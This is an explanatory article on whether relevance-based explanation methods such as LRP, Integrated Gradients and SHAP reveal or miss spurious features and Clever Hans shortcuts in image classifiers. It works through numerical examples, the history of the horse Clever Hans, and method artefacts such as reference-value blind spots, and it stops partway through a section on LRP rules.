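# Bias resistance in relevance-based explanation methods

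## Relevance maps, spurious features and the word "bias"

An attribution method scores each feature of an input for its contribution to a model's output. The scores for one input make up a relevance map, usually drawn as a heatmap over the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Researchers in explainable AI developed these methods because a deep neural network can have many millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them why the network labelled a photograph "horse".

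People use relevance maps mainly to find out whether a model gets right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays may have learned to respond to a hospital's tag in the corner of the film. Accuracy figures will not reveal this if the test films carry the same tags, but a relevance map that highlights the tag would. However, a map can mislead by highlighting a feature the model does not depend on or by missing one it does. Bias resistance in an explanation method concerns both errors.

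### The question behind a relevance map

A classifier turns an input, a list of numbers such as pixel values, into a score for each class. An attribution concerns one input and one of those scores. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the user wants to know which features mattered and by how much. The attribution gives one signed number per feature.

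The simplest case is a linear classifier, and Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from it. Its score is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where each x is a feature value, each w a weight fixed in training, and b a constant. A positive score means "yes, this class". Here the relevance of feature i is just its own term in the sum, Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. This choice has the properties that Samek and colleagues want from any explanation. The relevances add up to the score, apart from the constant. They depend both on what the image contains and on what the model does with it. And the sign has a meaning, since a positive number counts for the class and a negative one against it. (Heatmaps often show positive relevance in red and negative in blue.)

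Suppose a linear model with no constant term scores an image in which only two pixels matter. One belongs to the object and has value 1 and weight 2. The other belongs to a watermark and has value 2 and weight 1.5. The score is 2 + 3 = 5, the relevances are 2 and 3, and 60% of the relevance falls on the watermark. Setting the watermark pixel to 0 lowers the score by 3, the same as its relevance. In this model, relevance therefore agrees with reliance, which is how much the output changes when a feature is added, removed or altered, but that agreement isn't guaranteed in a deep network.

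### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A deep network has no single list of weights. It has layers of neurons, and neuron j in one layer takes the values xᵢ from the layer below, forms the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and passes on some function of zⱼ. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a way to carry the linear bookkeeping through such layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, first runs the network forward as usual. It then sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to the score and works backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum, and each input neuron adds up the portions it receives:

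Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Adding a hidden layer between the pixels and the output of the two-pixel example shows the steps. Hidden neuron A receives both pixels with weight 1, so its sum is 1 + 2 = 3. Hidden neuron B receives the object pixel with weight 1 and the watermark pixel with weight 0.5, so its sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The output adds A and B and is again 5. In the backward pass, A gets relevance 3 and B gets 2. A passes one third of its relevance to the object and two thirds to the watermark, while B splits its relevance evenly. The object ends with 1 + 1 = 2 and the watermark with 2 + 1 = 3, as before.

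In every layer of this example the relevances add up to 5. That is the conservation principle, which Bach and colleagues write as a chain of equal sums:

f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l+1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (pixels)

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

The plain rule breaks down when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If one input contributes 100 and another −99.9, the sum is 0.1, and the rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 1000 for one input and by −999 for the other. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabiliser ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ (a sum of zero counts as positive). This is the LRP-ε rule:

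Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The drawback is some loss of relevance. For a neuron with a positive sum, Bach and colleagues show that the portions passed down add up to Rⱼ · (1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε)). The constant bⱼ and the stabiliser ε can both absorb relevance, and a negative constant can add it. The size of the effect depends on the value chosen for ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses ε = 0.001, which would hardly alter the example. A study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, uses ε = 1 in the classification layer. With ε = 1 at the hidden neurons of the example, the pixels would receive about 1.42 and 2.17, so nearly 30% of the relevance would be lost and the watermark's share would rise slightly, to 60.5%.

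The share changes because a neuron with a small sum loses a larger fraction of its relevance than a neuron with a large one. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) states more generally that under most LRP rules every neuron in a layer passes down the same fraction of its relevance, but under the ε rule the fraction varies. Practitioners often welcome this effect. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes ε as a way to absorb relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory, which removes noise from the map. However, the rule can't distinguish noise from other relevance, so what it removes may not be noise.

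Conservation is also a weak guarantee, because, as Bach and colleagues point out, many different maps satisfy it and some of them make no sense. Adding a third pixel to the example, a bit of grass with value 1 and weight −1, lowers the score to 4. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives 1.33, 2 and 0.67. These sum to 4, but the grass now appears as evidence for the class when it was evidence against it.

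The LRP-αβ rule distributes α times a neuron's relevance over the inputs that pushed its sum up and −β times that relevance over the inputs that pushed it down. Bach and colleagues write a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1. Later papers, such as *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024), use a minus sign and give α = 2, β = 1 as a common setting. In the later notation, the rule preserves relevance only if β = α − 1, and even then a neuron's constant can absorb some. With α = 1 and β = 0, the map shows no negative evidence.

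LRP is thus a family of rules, and users combine them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applies LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ (which increases positive weights by an amount set by γ) in the middle layers, and a special rule for the pixels. Two LRP maps of the same network and image can therefore differ just because they were made with different rules.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

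The gradient of the score with respect to a feature measures how much the score would change if that feature changed a little. In a linear model it equals the weight, regardless of the feature's value. In the example, the gradient map therefore ranks the object pixel (2) above the watermark pixel (1.5), the reverse of the LRP ranking. Neither ranking is a mistake. As *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) explains, partial derivatives show what change would make an image more or less of a car, not what in the image is evidence for a car.

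Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. It gives 2 and 3 for the two pixels, the same scores as LRP. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Sarpong and Commey note that LRP-ε and gradient × input also coincide in ReLU networks without constants (strictly, when ε is negligible).

Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a reference x′, whose entries are the reference values, the values that stand for "feature absent", such as black or zero. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

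IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. It adds the features to an empty input one after another, records how much the output changes when feature i joins, and averages that change over all possible orders. If v(S) stands for the output when only the features in the set S are present, and d for the number of features, then

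φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features, so software uses samples. The software also needs a substitute for each missing feature. It can fill in reference values or average over the values that are likely in the data, given the features still present. The two methods agree only if the features are independent of each other. A watermark that tends to appear with horses is not independent of the horse, so the choice of method matters most in the cases where people look for hidden cues.

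The methods give the following numbers for the three-pixel image with score 4. The reference is zero, and each LRP rule works on a single layer without a constant.

| Method | Object | Watermark | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 4.8 | −4 | 4 |
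| LRP-αβ with α = 1, β = 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 4 |

Blanking out the watermark lowers this score by 3, but the αβ rule with α = 2 assigns the watermark a relevance of 4.8, which is more than the whole score. So even when a map highlights the right pixel, its values may not measure how much the model relies on that pixel.

The methods in the second row agree only because the model is linear. Sarpong and Commey use the nonlinear model f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1 but would be 0 if either feature were 0. With zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each feature one half. Gradient × input gives each feature 1, for a total of twice the output. If only the reference changes, to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1.

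### Spurious features and a horse in Berlin

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The watermark is a spurious feature if it appears mostly on pictures of a single class. If it appeared equally often on all classes, it would not predict the label, but it would still be a dataset artefact, meaning something introduced by the way people collected or processed the data.

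Spurious features often owe their predictive power to a confounder, a third variable that influences both the feature and the label. Suppose one hospital treats the severe cases and also stamps its films with its own tag. The hospital is then the confounder and the tag is the spurious feature, though machine-learning papers often call the tag itself a confounder. Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns to rely on such a feature instead of the one its designers intended. Ordinary training does not discourage this, since the shortcut lowers the error just as well and may be easier to learn. A model that gives right answers in this way is a Clever Hans predictor. Samek and colleagues mention a competition-winning model that recognised horse pictures by a copyright tag, and they warn that such models are very hard to detect with standard performance measures such as cross-validation.

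A model does not necessarily rely on a spurious feature in the data. It can also rely on a feature that predicts nothing by itself, such as a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label but helps to cancel noise in another feature.

The name comes from Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, the calendar and music, mostly by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen concluded that no tricks were involved. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then reported tests comparing how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of the 42 tests where the questioner knew the number and 8% of the 49 where no one did. When shown an 8 that no person could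 see, he tapped 14. He got 29 of 31 addition problems right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when no one did.

To find the cue, Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

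The first tests with blinders had been less conclusive because von Osten had supplied a small pair that let Hans peer round the edge. In 39 of the 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen anything, and Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which would have suggested that Hans needed no visual cue. Someone testing whether a model relies on a watermark can make the same mistake by covering only part of it.

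Hans's accuracy didn't show how he got his answers, because the questioner knew the solution in every public performance. To find out, Pfungst had to separate the cue from the correct answer. Researchers can do the same with an image classifier by adding the watermark to pictures or removing it. A relevance map is meant to take less work, using a single picture to suggest which cue to test.

### Three meanings of "bias"

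In most writing on machine learning, bias means a skew in the data that a model then learns. Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques*, where they name bias as a source of faulty decisions that originates in the data. The X-ray tag is an example of this kind of bias. A faithful map should show such a bias if the model has learned it, so a map that shows one may be working correctly.

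In statistics, "bias" also means a measuring procedure's tendency to err consistently in the same direction, and attribution methods can be biased in this sense. A method that gave sharp edges high scores regardless of what the network had learned would be biased even if the data and the model were sound. The high scores would be an explanation artefact, a pattern that comes from the method or the image rather than from what the model learned.

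Finally, engineers call the constant bⱼ inside a neuron its bias. The constant shifts the neuron's sum up or down, and the term implies no fault. Vukadin and colleagues write it as the weight of an extra input that always has the value 1. Samek and colleagues use "bias" in two of these senses within a few pages, first for skews that explanations can help remove from training data, then for the constant that keeps relevances from adding up exactly to the score.

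These senses of "bias" are separate, but the constant can make the method biased. Bach and colleagues allow users to redistribute the relevance that a constant absorbs, and one of their examples for a linear classifier divides it equally among the inputs. If we give the two-pixel classifier a constant of 1 and add eight blank pixels to the image, the score becomes 6 and each of the ten pixels receives an extra 0.1. The relevances still add up to the score, but the eight blank pixels appear faintly positive, with a total relevance of 0.8, although they didn't affect the score.

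## What it means for an explanation method to resist bias

A search found no agreed definition of bias resistance in explanation methods. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a more general gap in the field, where researchers tend to design an algorithm first and rarely state what a user may conclude from its scores.

Papers that mention resistance to bias are usually describing classifiers. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) use "background bias resistance" for a network's ability to ignore misleading backgrounds. "Spurious" has no fixed meaning either. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) counts a feature as spurious on any of several grounds. One is that the feature lacks semantic relevance but gets a high score from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a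 network's outputs around one input. If this were the only ground, a shortcut that LIME overlooked would not count as spurious, so LIME could never miss a spurious feature.

### Four conditions

The following conditions are candidates for a definition. Most of them appear in the literature under other names.

1. Detection: if the model relies on a spurious feature, the map marks it.
2. No false alarm: if the model does not rely on the feature, the map leaves it unmarked.
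3. Neutrality: the scores do not depend on a feature's brightness, encoding or position as such.
4. Informativeness: the map marks only features that have a statistical association with the target.

An explanation method marks a feature when it gives that feature a score far enough from zero, positive or negative. Someone has to choose this threshold, and a stricter one means fewer false alarms but more missed shortcuts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the search for spurious features as a statistical test. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures detection and false alarms separately, using one model that relies on a planted cue and another that does not.

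The neutrality condition includes the words "as such" because a model may really respond to brightness or position, and the map should then show it. The condition rules out differences that come from the method. Suppose an engineer recodes the watermark pixel in the two-pixel example as 2 minus its old value, so that 2 becomes 0, and adjusts the classifier so that every picture keeps its score. Gradient × input and the plain LRP rule now give the watermark 0 instead of 3, because both multiply the pixel's weight by its value, which is now 0. The missing 3 is now in the classifier's constant term. Integrated Gradients still gives 3, provided the engineer recodes the reference value too.

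*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses "bias" to mean that attributions for language models systematically favour certain words or positions. This skew can come from the attribution method, the type of model, or even the random seed used in training. Skewed scores therefore do not prove that the method itself is biased.

Unlike the other conditions, informativeness concerns the data as well as the model. Its formal version is the statistical association property (SAP). Haufe and colleagues argue that LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME do not have this property, although *Feature salience* (2026) reports that developers and users widely believe they do.

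### What a user concludes from the map

The first two conditions give a table with two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong.

| | Map marks the spurious feature | Map leaves it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on it | Detection: the user finds a real shortcut | Missed shortcut: the user wrongly concludes that the model ignores the feature, and may put it to use |
| Model does not rely on it | False alarm: the user wrongly concludes that the model is a Clever Hans predictor, and may discard or retrain a sound model | Correct: the user has no reason to suspect the feature |

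A user who gets a false alarm can remove the watermark and see whether the output changes, but a missed shortcut gives them no reason to run that test.

A single success belongs in the upper left cell and gives little information about the others. *Feature salience* describes how Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) saw a photographer's watermark in an LRP map and then confirmed that the watermark was specific to one class. Together, these findings became a powerful argument that LRP can reveal shortcuts systematically. But we also need maps from a model that ignores watermarks to know how often LRP marks them anyway.

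Bilodeau and colleagues measure a test's success by its sensitivity, the probability that it marks a feature the model relies on, and its specificity, the probability that it doesn't mark a feature the model does not rely on. Marking everything gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so guessing yields a sum of 1 either way. They prove that, for a rich enough class of models, no test based on a complete and linear attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, can guarantee a higher sum. "Linear" here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

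Under completeness, a feature can get the same score in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. For example, suppose two models each have a single feature, with value 2 and reference 0. The first model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The second model's output stays at 0 until the feature reaches 1, then rises to 1 at 2. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, because both outputs rise by 1 between the reference and the input. But a small change around 2 affects only the second model's output.

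The theorem is a worst-case result, and its proof assumes that the reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user asks about. That assumption fails if the user wants to know what happens when the feature takes the reference value itself, which matters for watermarks. Blanking out the feature lowers both outputs by 1, so the feature's score is correct for that question. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to LRP, which distributes the model's output score rather than its difference from a reference. The theorem does establish that "reliance" means little until someone specifies the change to the feature.

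The table also records reliance only as yes or no, and a user may need more than that. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) set five requirements for an explanation meant to detect bias. It should identify the cause, such as gender or image quality, and show the degree of bias so that the user can compare it with a tolerable level. It should also handle several causes at once, take less effort than labelling the data by hand, and make sense to a trained person without adding that person's own prejudices.

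They trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses, varying the proportion of men and women in each class, and examined 200 maps per network from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions using the gradients at a late layer. They counted a map as indicating bias if it highlighted the face, hair or another feature linked to gender. When all the doctors in the training images were men and all the nurses women, or the reverse, accuracy differed by 19 to 26 percentage points between people who fitted the pattern and those who did not. In each case, 19% of the maps indicated bias, compared with 16% for the balanced network, whose accuracy gap was no more than 4 points.

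The difference is six maps in 200, which could easily be chance. Some of the balanced network's 32 maps may not be false alarms, since a network can use faces without favouring a gender. Either way, the share of suspicious maps barely changed with the degree of bias. It was also difficult to assess several causes of bias at once. In a network trained to associate basketball with both men and red jerseys, most maps highlighted the jersey and shorts, and the effect of gender was hard to estimate.

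### Faithfulness, plausibility and robust models

Faithfulness is the broader requirement that a map match the model's behaviour. Haufe and colleagues describe the usual test, in which researchers remove or obscure the features with high scores and see whether the model's performance drops. A map can do well on this test and still miss a shortcut. If the object accounts for 95% of a score and the watermark for 5%, a map that attributes the whole score to the object is nearly right, but it omits the watermark, which can decide the label when two classes are close. The test can also favour methods that violate informativeness. Removing a suppressor variable makes predictions worse, so a method that gives it a high score appears faithful.

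Other quality measures have similar gaps. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) put four pictures in a mosaic, two of them from the class being explained, and measure the share of positive relevance that falls on those two. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. If every picture of the class had the same watermark, a map with all its relevance on the watermarks would also score 1.

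Plausibility is how convincing a map looks to people. Arias-Duart and colleagues warn that false explanations can be easier to interpret than accurate ones, and that a map centred on the background may accurately show what the model learned. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* that looking at feature contributions is not enough to draw reliable conclusions about a model, because confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, can mislead the viewer. For example, a radiologist who sees relevance on a tumour may trust the model for that reason alone.

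A model's robustness is separate from an explanation method's resistance to bias, since a good map of a biased classifier shows the bias. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that some methods keep to realistic-looking images when they vary the input, which may obscure a particular model's biases. Such a method could produce more natural maps but make bias harder to detect.

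### Cases that strain the conditions

Sometimes a model relies on the absence of a spurious feature. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept would lower its activation. They trained a small network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. For the "no green pixel" output, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels that were present, although the network also had a negative connection from its green detector. LRP has the same problem with a missing watermark if the pixels where it would be have the value 0, because those pixels get no relevance in the first layer however much the model depends on the watermark's absence.

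A second experiment shows how misleading this can be. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign picture in a set of skin lesions and to none of the malignant ones. An ordinary network learned the shortcut, and 40% of the relevance on its benign pictures fell on the patch. They then trained a network with a penalty for relevance on the patch, which reduced the share to 8%. The new network was right on 88% of malignant pictures without a patch, but on only 17% when the patch was added. It still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant", even though it had mostly stopped treating it as evidence for "benign".

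Hesse and colleagues expose this by explaining the "malignant" score on benign pictures, where the patch has negative relevance. Penalising that relevance as well raised the 17% to 43%, which is a clear improvement but still leaves much of the shortcut in place.

The remedy depends on having pictures that contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that was trained with a planted patch and misclassified a picture without one. Grad-CAM could not show the patch, so the researchers traced the error to the training images. For this situation, Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps of a biased and a normal model on pictures without the cue. If the maps look alike, the user gets no warning of the bias. A definition of detection therefore has to specify which pictures the user examines and which class score the map explains.

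Which class score is explained matters even when the cue is visible. Bassi and colleagues argue, from how LRP works and from earlier research, that a background feature can decide the outcome by lowering the scores of the losing classes, and that a map of the winning class may not show it. For example, suppose the animal in a picture contributes 4 to the "horse" score and 5 to the "dog" score, while a watermark contributes nothing to "horse" and −3 to "dog". "Horse" wins by 4 to 2, and its map highlights only the animal. Without the watermark, "dog" would win by 5 to 4.

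One solution is to explain a quantity that depends on all the classes. Bassi and colleagues use ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability the network assigns to a class. With two classes, this equals the difference between their scores. In the example the difference is 2. The animal contributes −1 and the watermark +3, so the watermark now dominates the map.

The earlier map, with its clean outline of a horse, is worse even though most people would prefer it, because it removes the one sign that the model needs checking. A developer who chooses a method by how neatly its maps cover the object may end up with the one that best hides the model's shortcuts.

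Redundant cues make it unclear what it means for a model to rely on a cue. Suppose a hospital's films have both a tag and a distinctive border, each with the value 1, and the model outputs the larger of the two values. Removing either cue alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. SHAP with a zero reference gives each cue a score of one half. These scores are two false alarms if reliance is judged by removing one cue at a time, but a correct detection if it is judged by removing both together.

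Methods differ in how they divide credit among such redundant features. *Greedy PIG* (2023) proves that Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives them equal scores, and that enough copies of one top-scoring feature can push all the others out of the top ranks. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) found that ablation, which scores each feature by how much the model's performance drops without it, gave near-zero importance to two heavily correlated features. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) therefore scores groups of related features directly. For bias detection, this means testing suspected cues together as well as separately, which only works if the user suspects all the related cues.

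Some shortcuts are spread over the whole image. If all the films from one hospital are slightly lighter, the model may use overall lightness. Tong and Kagal argue, without testing it, that people would miss biases in lighting or image quality because they expect to find an object in the map. Suppose a model's score is just the average brightness of the picture. LRP then gives each pixel a relevance equal to its brightness divided by the number of pixels, so the relevance map is a faint copy of the photograph. Every score in the map is correct, but it looks as if the model had studied the whole scene. The map marks the shortcut everywhere, but users miss it because they cannot tell what the marked pixels have in common. The blur that Adebayo and colleagues tested is an easier case, because they applied it only to the background.

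### Why the definition has to name a purpose

Detection and informativeness can conflict. A method that uses only the network and one input has no information about which features are spurious, so it can guarantee detection only by marking every feature the model relies on, including suppressor variables. For example, a model might use the exposure of an X-ray to correct its reading of the tissue, even if exposure has no association with the disease. Informativeness then requires the map to leave exposure unmarked. But the same network with the same weights could have been trained on data in which exposure did predict the disease because one hospital used different settings, and detection would then require the map to mark exposure. The method produces the same map in both cases, so the map must violate one of the two conditions.

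Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe a related choice within SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, and left out body mass index (BMI). If SHAP ignores the correlations between features when it fills in missing values, BMI gets a score of zero. If it fills in values that are likely given the other features, BMI gets credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Under the second condition, this credit is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues point out that it can still be useful, since a model might depend indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its designers excluded.

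They argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to change a model's decision needs scores that are true to the model, and someone looking for a biological mechanism needs scores that are true to the data. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that breaks the links. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug so that the responses depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that respects the links recovered more of those 40, because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had ignored. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still distinguishes between being true to the model and being true to the data.

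Haufe and colleagues argue that different users need different things from an explanation. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model relies on, including suppressors. A regulator who sees relevance assigned to an applicant's sex needs to know whether the model uses sex as a predictor or to cancel an irrelevant difference in another feature. A physician wants to rule out cues with no biological meaning. They conclude that no current method can meet all three needs.

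For a user looking for shortcuts, the first two conditions matter most, applied to a specific change in a specific feature. Under those conditions, an explanation that marks a suppressor describes the model correctly. The user is mistaken only if they take the mark as proof that the feature predicts the label, which they would have to check in the data.

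## Distortions produced by the attribution method

Common attribution methods break the neutrality condition in several ways, and the easiest to prove concerns features that happen to have the reference value.

### Features equal to the reference value

Many methods multiply a feature's distance from its reference value by some measure of how the model responds to it. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, write such scores as

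φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Kᵢ(f, x, x′)

where x′ᵢ is the reference value and K can be any function of the model and the two inputs. If xᵢ = x′ᵢ, the first factor is zero, and so is the score, however much the prediction depends on the feature.

Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT all have this form, so the proof for each is a single line. In Integrated Gradients, K is the average gradient along the path. In LRP, the reference is zero, and K is a modified gradient that replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of the neuron's output to its input. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network, uses a ratio of differences instead. SHAP with fixed reference values has the same bias because replacing a feature that already equals its reference value changes nothing, so every term in that feature's average is zero.

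Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a dark dog. When black is the reference, the fully black parts of its coat get no relevance, even if they are the main reason for the prediction. A black watermark would get no relevance for the same reason.

They describe the zero reference as black, but whether it is black depends on how the software prepares the image. Their own network for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, first subtracts the average red, green and blue values, which are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero is then a warm mid-grey, while a black pixel has values around −2. In such a network, LRP would miss a watermark of that grey but could assign plenty of relevance to a black one.

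Using several references does not necessarily help. Hsieh and colleagues show that averaging LRP over many references only moves the blind spot to their mean, so an even mix of black and white references would hide mid-grey pixels. Expected Gradients, which draws its references from a distribution, avoids the exact zero, but Hsieh and colleagues expect it to give lower scores to values close to that distribution. They leave the size of this effect to future work. LRP users can also choose a first-layer rule that ignores pixel values, such as the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. But a neuron then gives a black pixel and a white pixel equal shares whenever their weights have the same size, which loses information about what is in the picture.

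The usual deletion test does not expose the problem because it also relies on a reference value. If a watermark is already black, blacking it out has no effect, so the test does not penalize a map that omits it. Hsieh and colleagues prove the same for tests that insert features one at a time, and they point out that a blurred reference causes a similar problem when the important part of the picture is already blurred.

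One alternative is to find the smallest change, confined to a given set of features, that changes the model's prediction. In a handwritten 2, this approach marks white strokes that would make the digit resemble a 7 if they were darker. It also marks parts of the black background that would turn the digit into a 0, 8 or 9 if they were white, so black pixels can matter. The exact smallest change is too hard to compute for a modern network. The method instead uses an adversarial attack (a search for small changes that fool the model), which gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest change.

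### Encoding and constant terms

LRP has no explicit reference, but the input encoding sets one implicitly, which is why the recoded watermark pixel lost its relevance. The same happens in the model f = wx, where the feature's relevance at x = 1 is w. Recoding the feature as u = 1 − x turns the model into f = w − wu, and the relevance at the same input, where u = 0, is 0.

The discrepancy reverses when x = 0. The first encoding then gives the feature no relevance, while in the second, u = 1 and the relevance is −w, which cancels the constant. So one map shows a white pixel as evidence for the class, and the other shows a black pixel as evidence against it. Both maps correctly describe the same function, relative to different zeros. Inverting the colours of an image recodes every pixel in this way.

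Relevance lost to constants can compound across the layers of a deep network. If constants supply half of every neuron's sum in four successive layers, the plain LRP rule passes down half of the relevance at each layer, and only one sixteenth of the score reaches the pixels. Negative constants increase the relevance instead. A neuron whose inputs contribute 2 and whose constant is −1 has a sum of 1, so it passes down twice the relevance it received. The strength of a map therefore depends partly on how much of each neuron's sum training happened to assign to weighted inputs and how much to constants.

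Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the constants altogether. A ReLU network without constants has the property that F(αx) = αF(x) for any α of zero or more, so doubling every input value doubles the output. The gradient is then the same at every point on the straight line from zero to x, and averaging it along that line changes nothing. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference therefore reduces to gradient × input:

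IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

The scores add up to the full output, since an input of zero now gives an output of zero. They also take only one gradient calculation, while Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300. Hesse and colleagues prove a more general result: if the output grows with the k-th power of α, the right-hand side is divided by k. This explains why gradient × input gave exactly twice the scores of Integrated Gradients in the earlier example f = x₁ · x₂, where k is 2.

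Removing the constants reportedly had a surprisingly minor effect on accuracy in two application domains. The change doesn't remove reference-value bias, because a feature with the value zero still gets a score of zero. It also restricts the model to one encoding. The recoded model w − wu needs its constant, so a network without constants cannot represent it unless the engineer adds another input to replace the constant.

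Image corruption can alter a map without any recoding. Suppose blur replaces the two pixel values in the earlier example, 1 for the object and 2 for the watermark, with their average of 1.5. With weights of 2 and 1.5, the relevances change from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2.25, and the watermark's share falls from 60% to 43%. The new map is correct for the blurred picture, but the model has not changed, and someone who assumes the map also describes the sharp picture will underestimate the watermark's share.

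### Maps that lose contact with the later layers

Some LRP rules have a more serious defect. With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ rule passes relevance only to inputs that increased a neuron's sum. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that this makes the relevance map nearly independent of the network's last layers, including the one that decides between the classes.

The backward pass can be treated as a series of matrix multiplications. Each layer's matrix records what fraction of each neuron's relevance goes to each of its inputs. Under the positive-only rule, none of these fractions is negative, so every neuron's relevance ends up as a weighted average of the patterns that the layer below can produce. Repeating this averaging over many layers makes the results more and more alike.

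A network with two neurons in every layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that in each layer the first neuron gives 70% of its relevance to the first input and 30% to the second, and that the second neuron gives 40% and 60%. Starting with all the relevance on either the first or the second output neuron gives these shares for the first pixel:

| Layers passed | Explaining output 1 | Explaining output 2 | Difference |
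|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 2 | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| 4 | 57.5% | 56.7% | 0.8 points |

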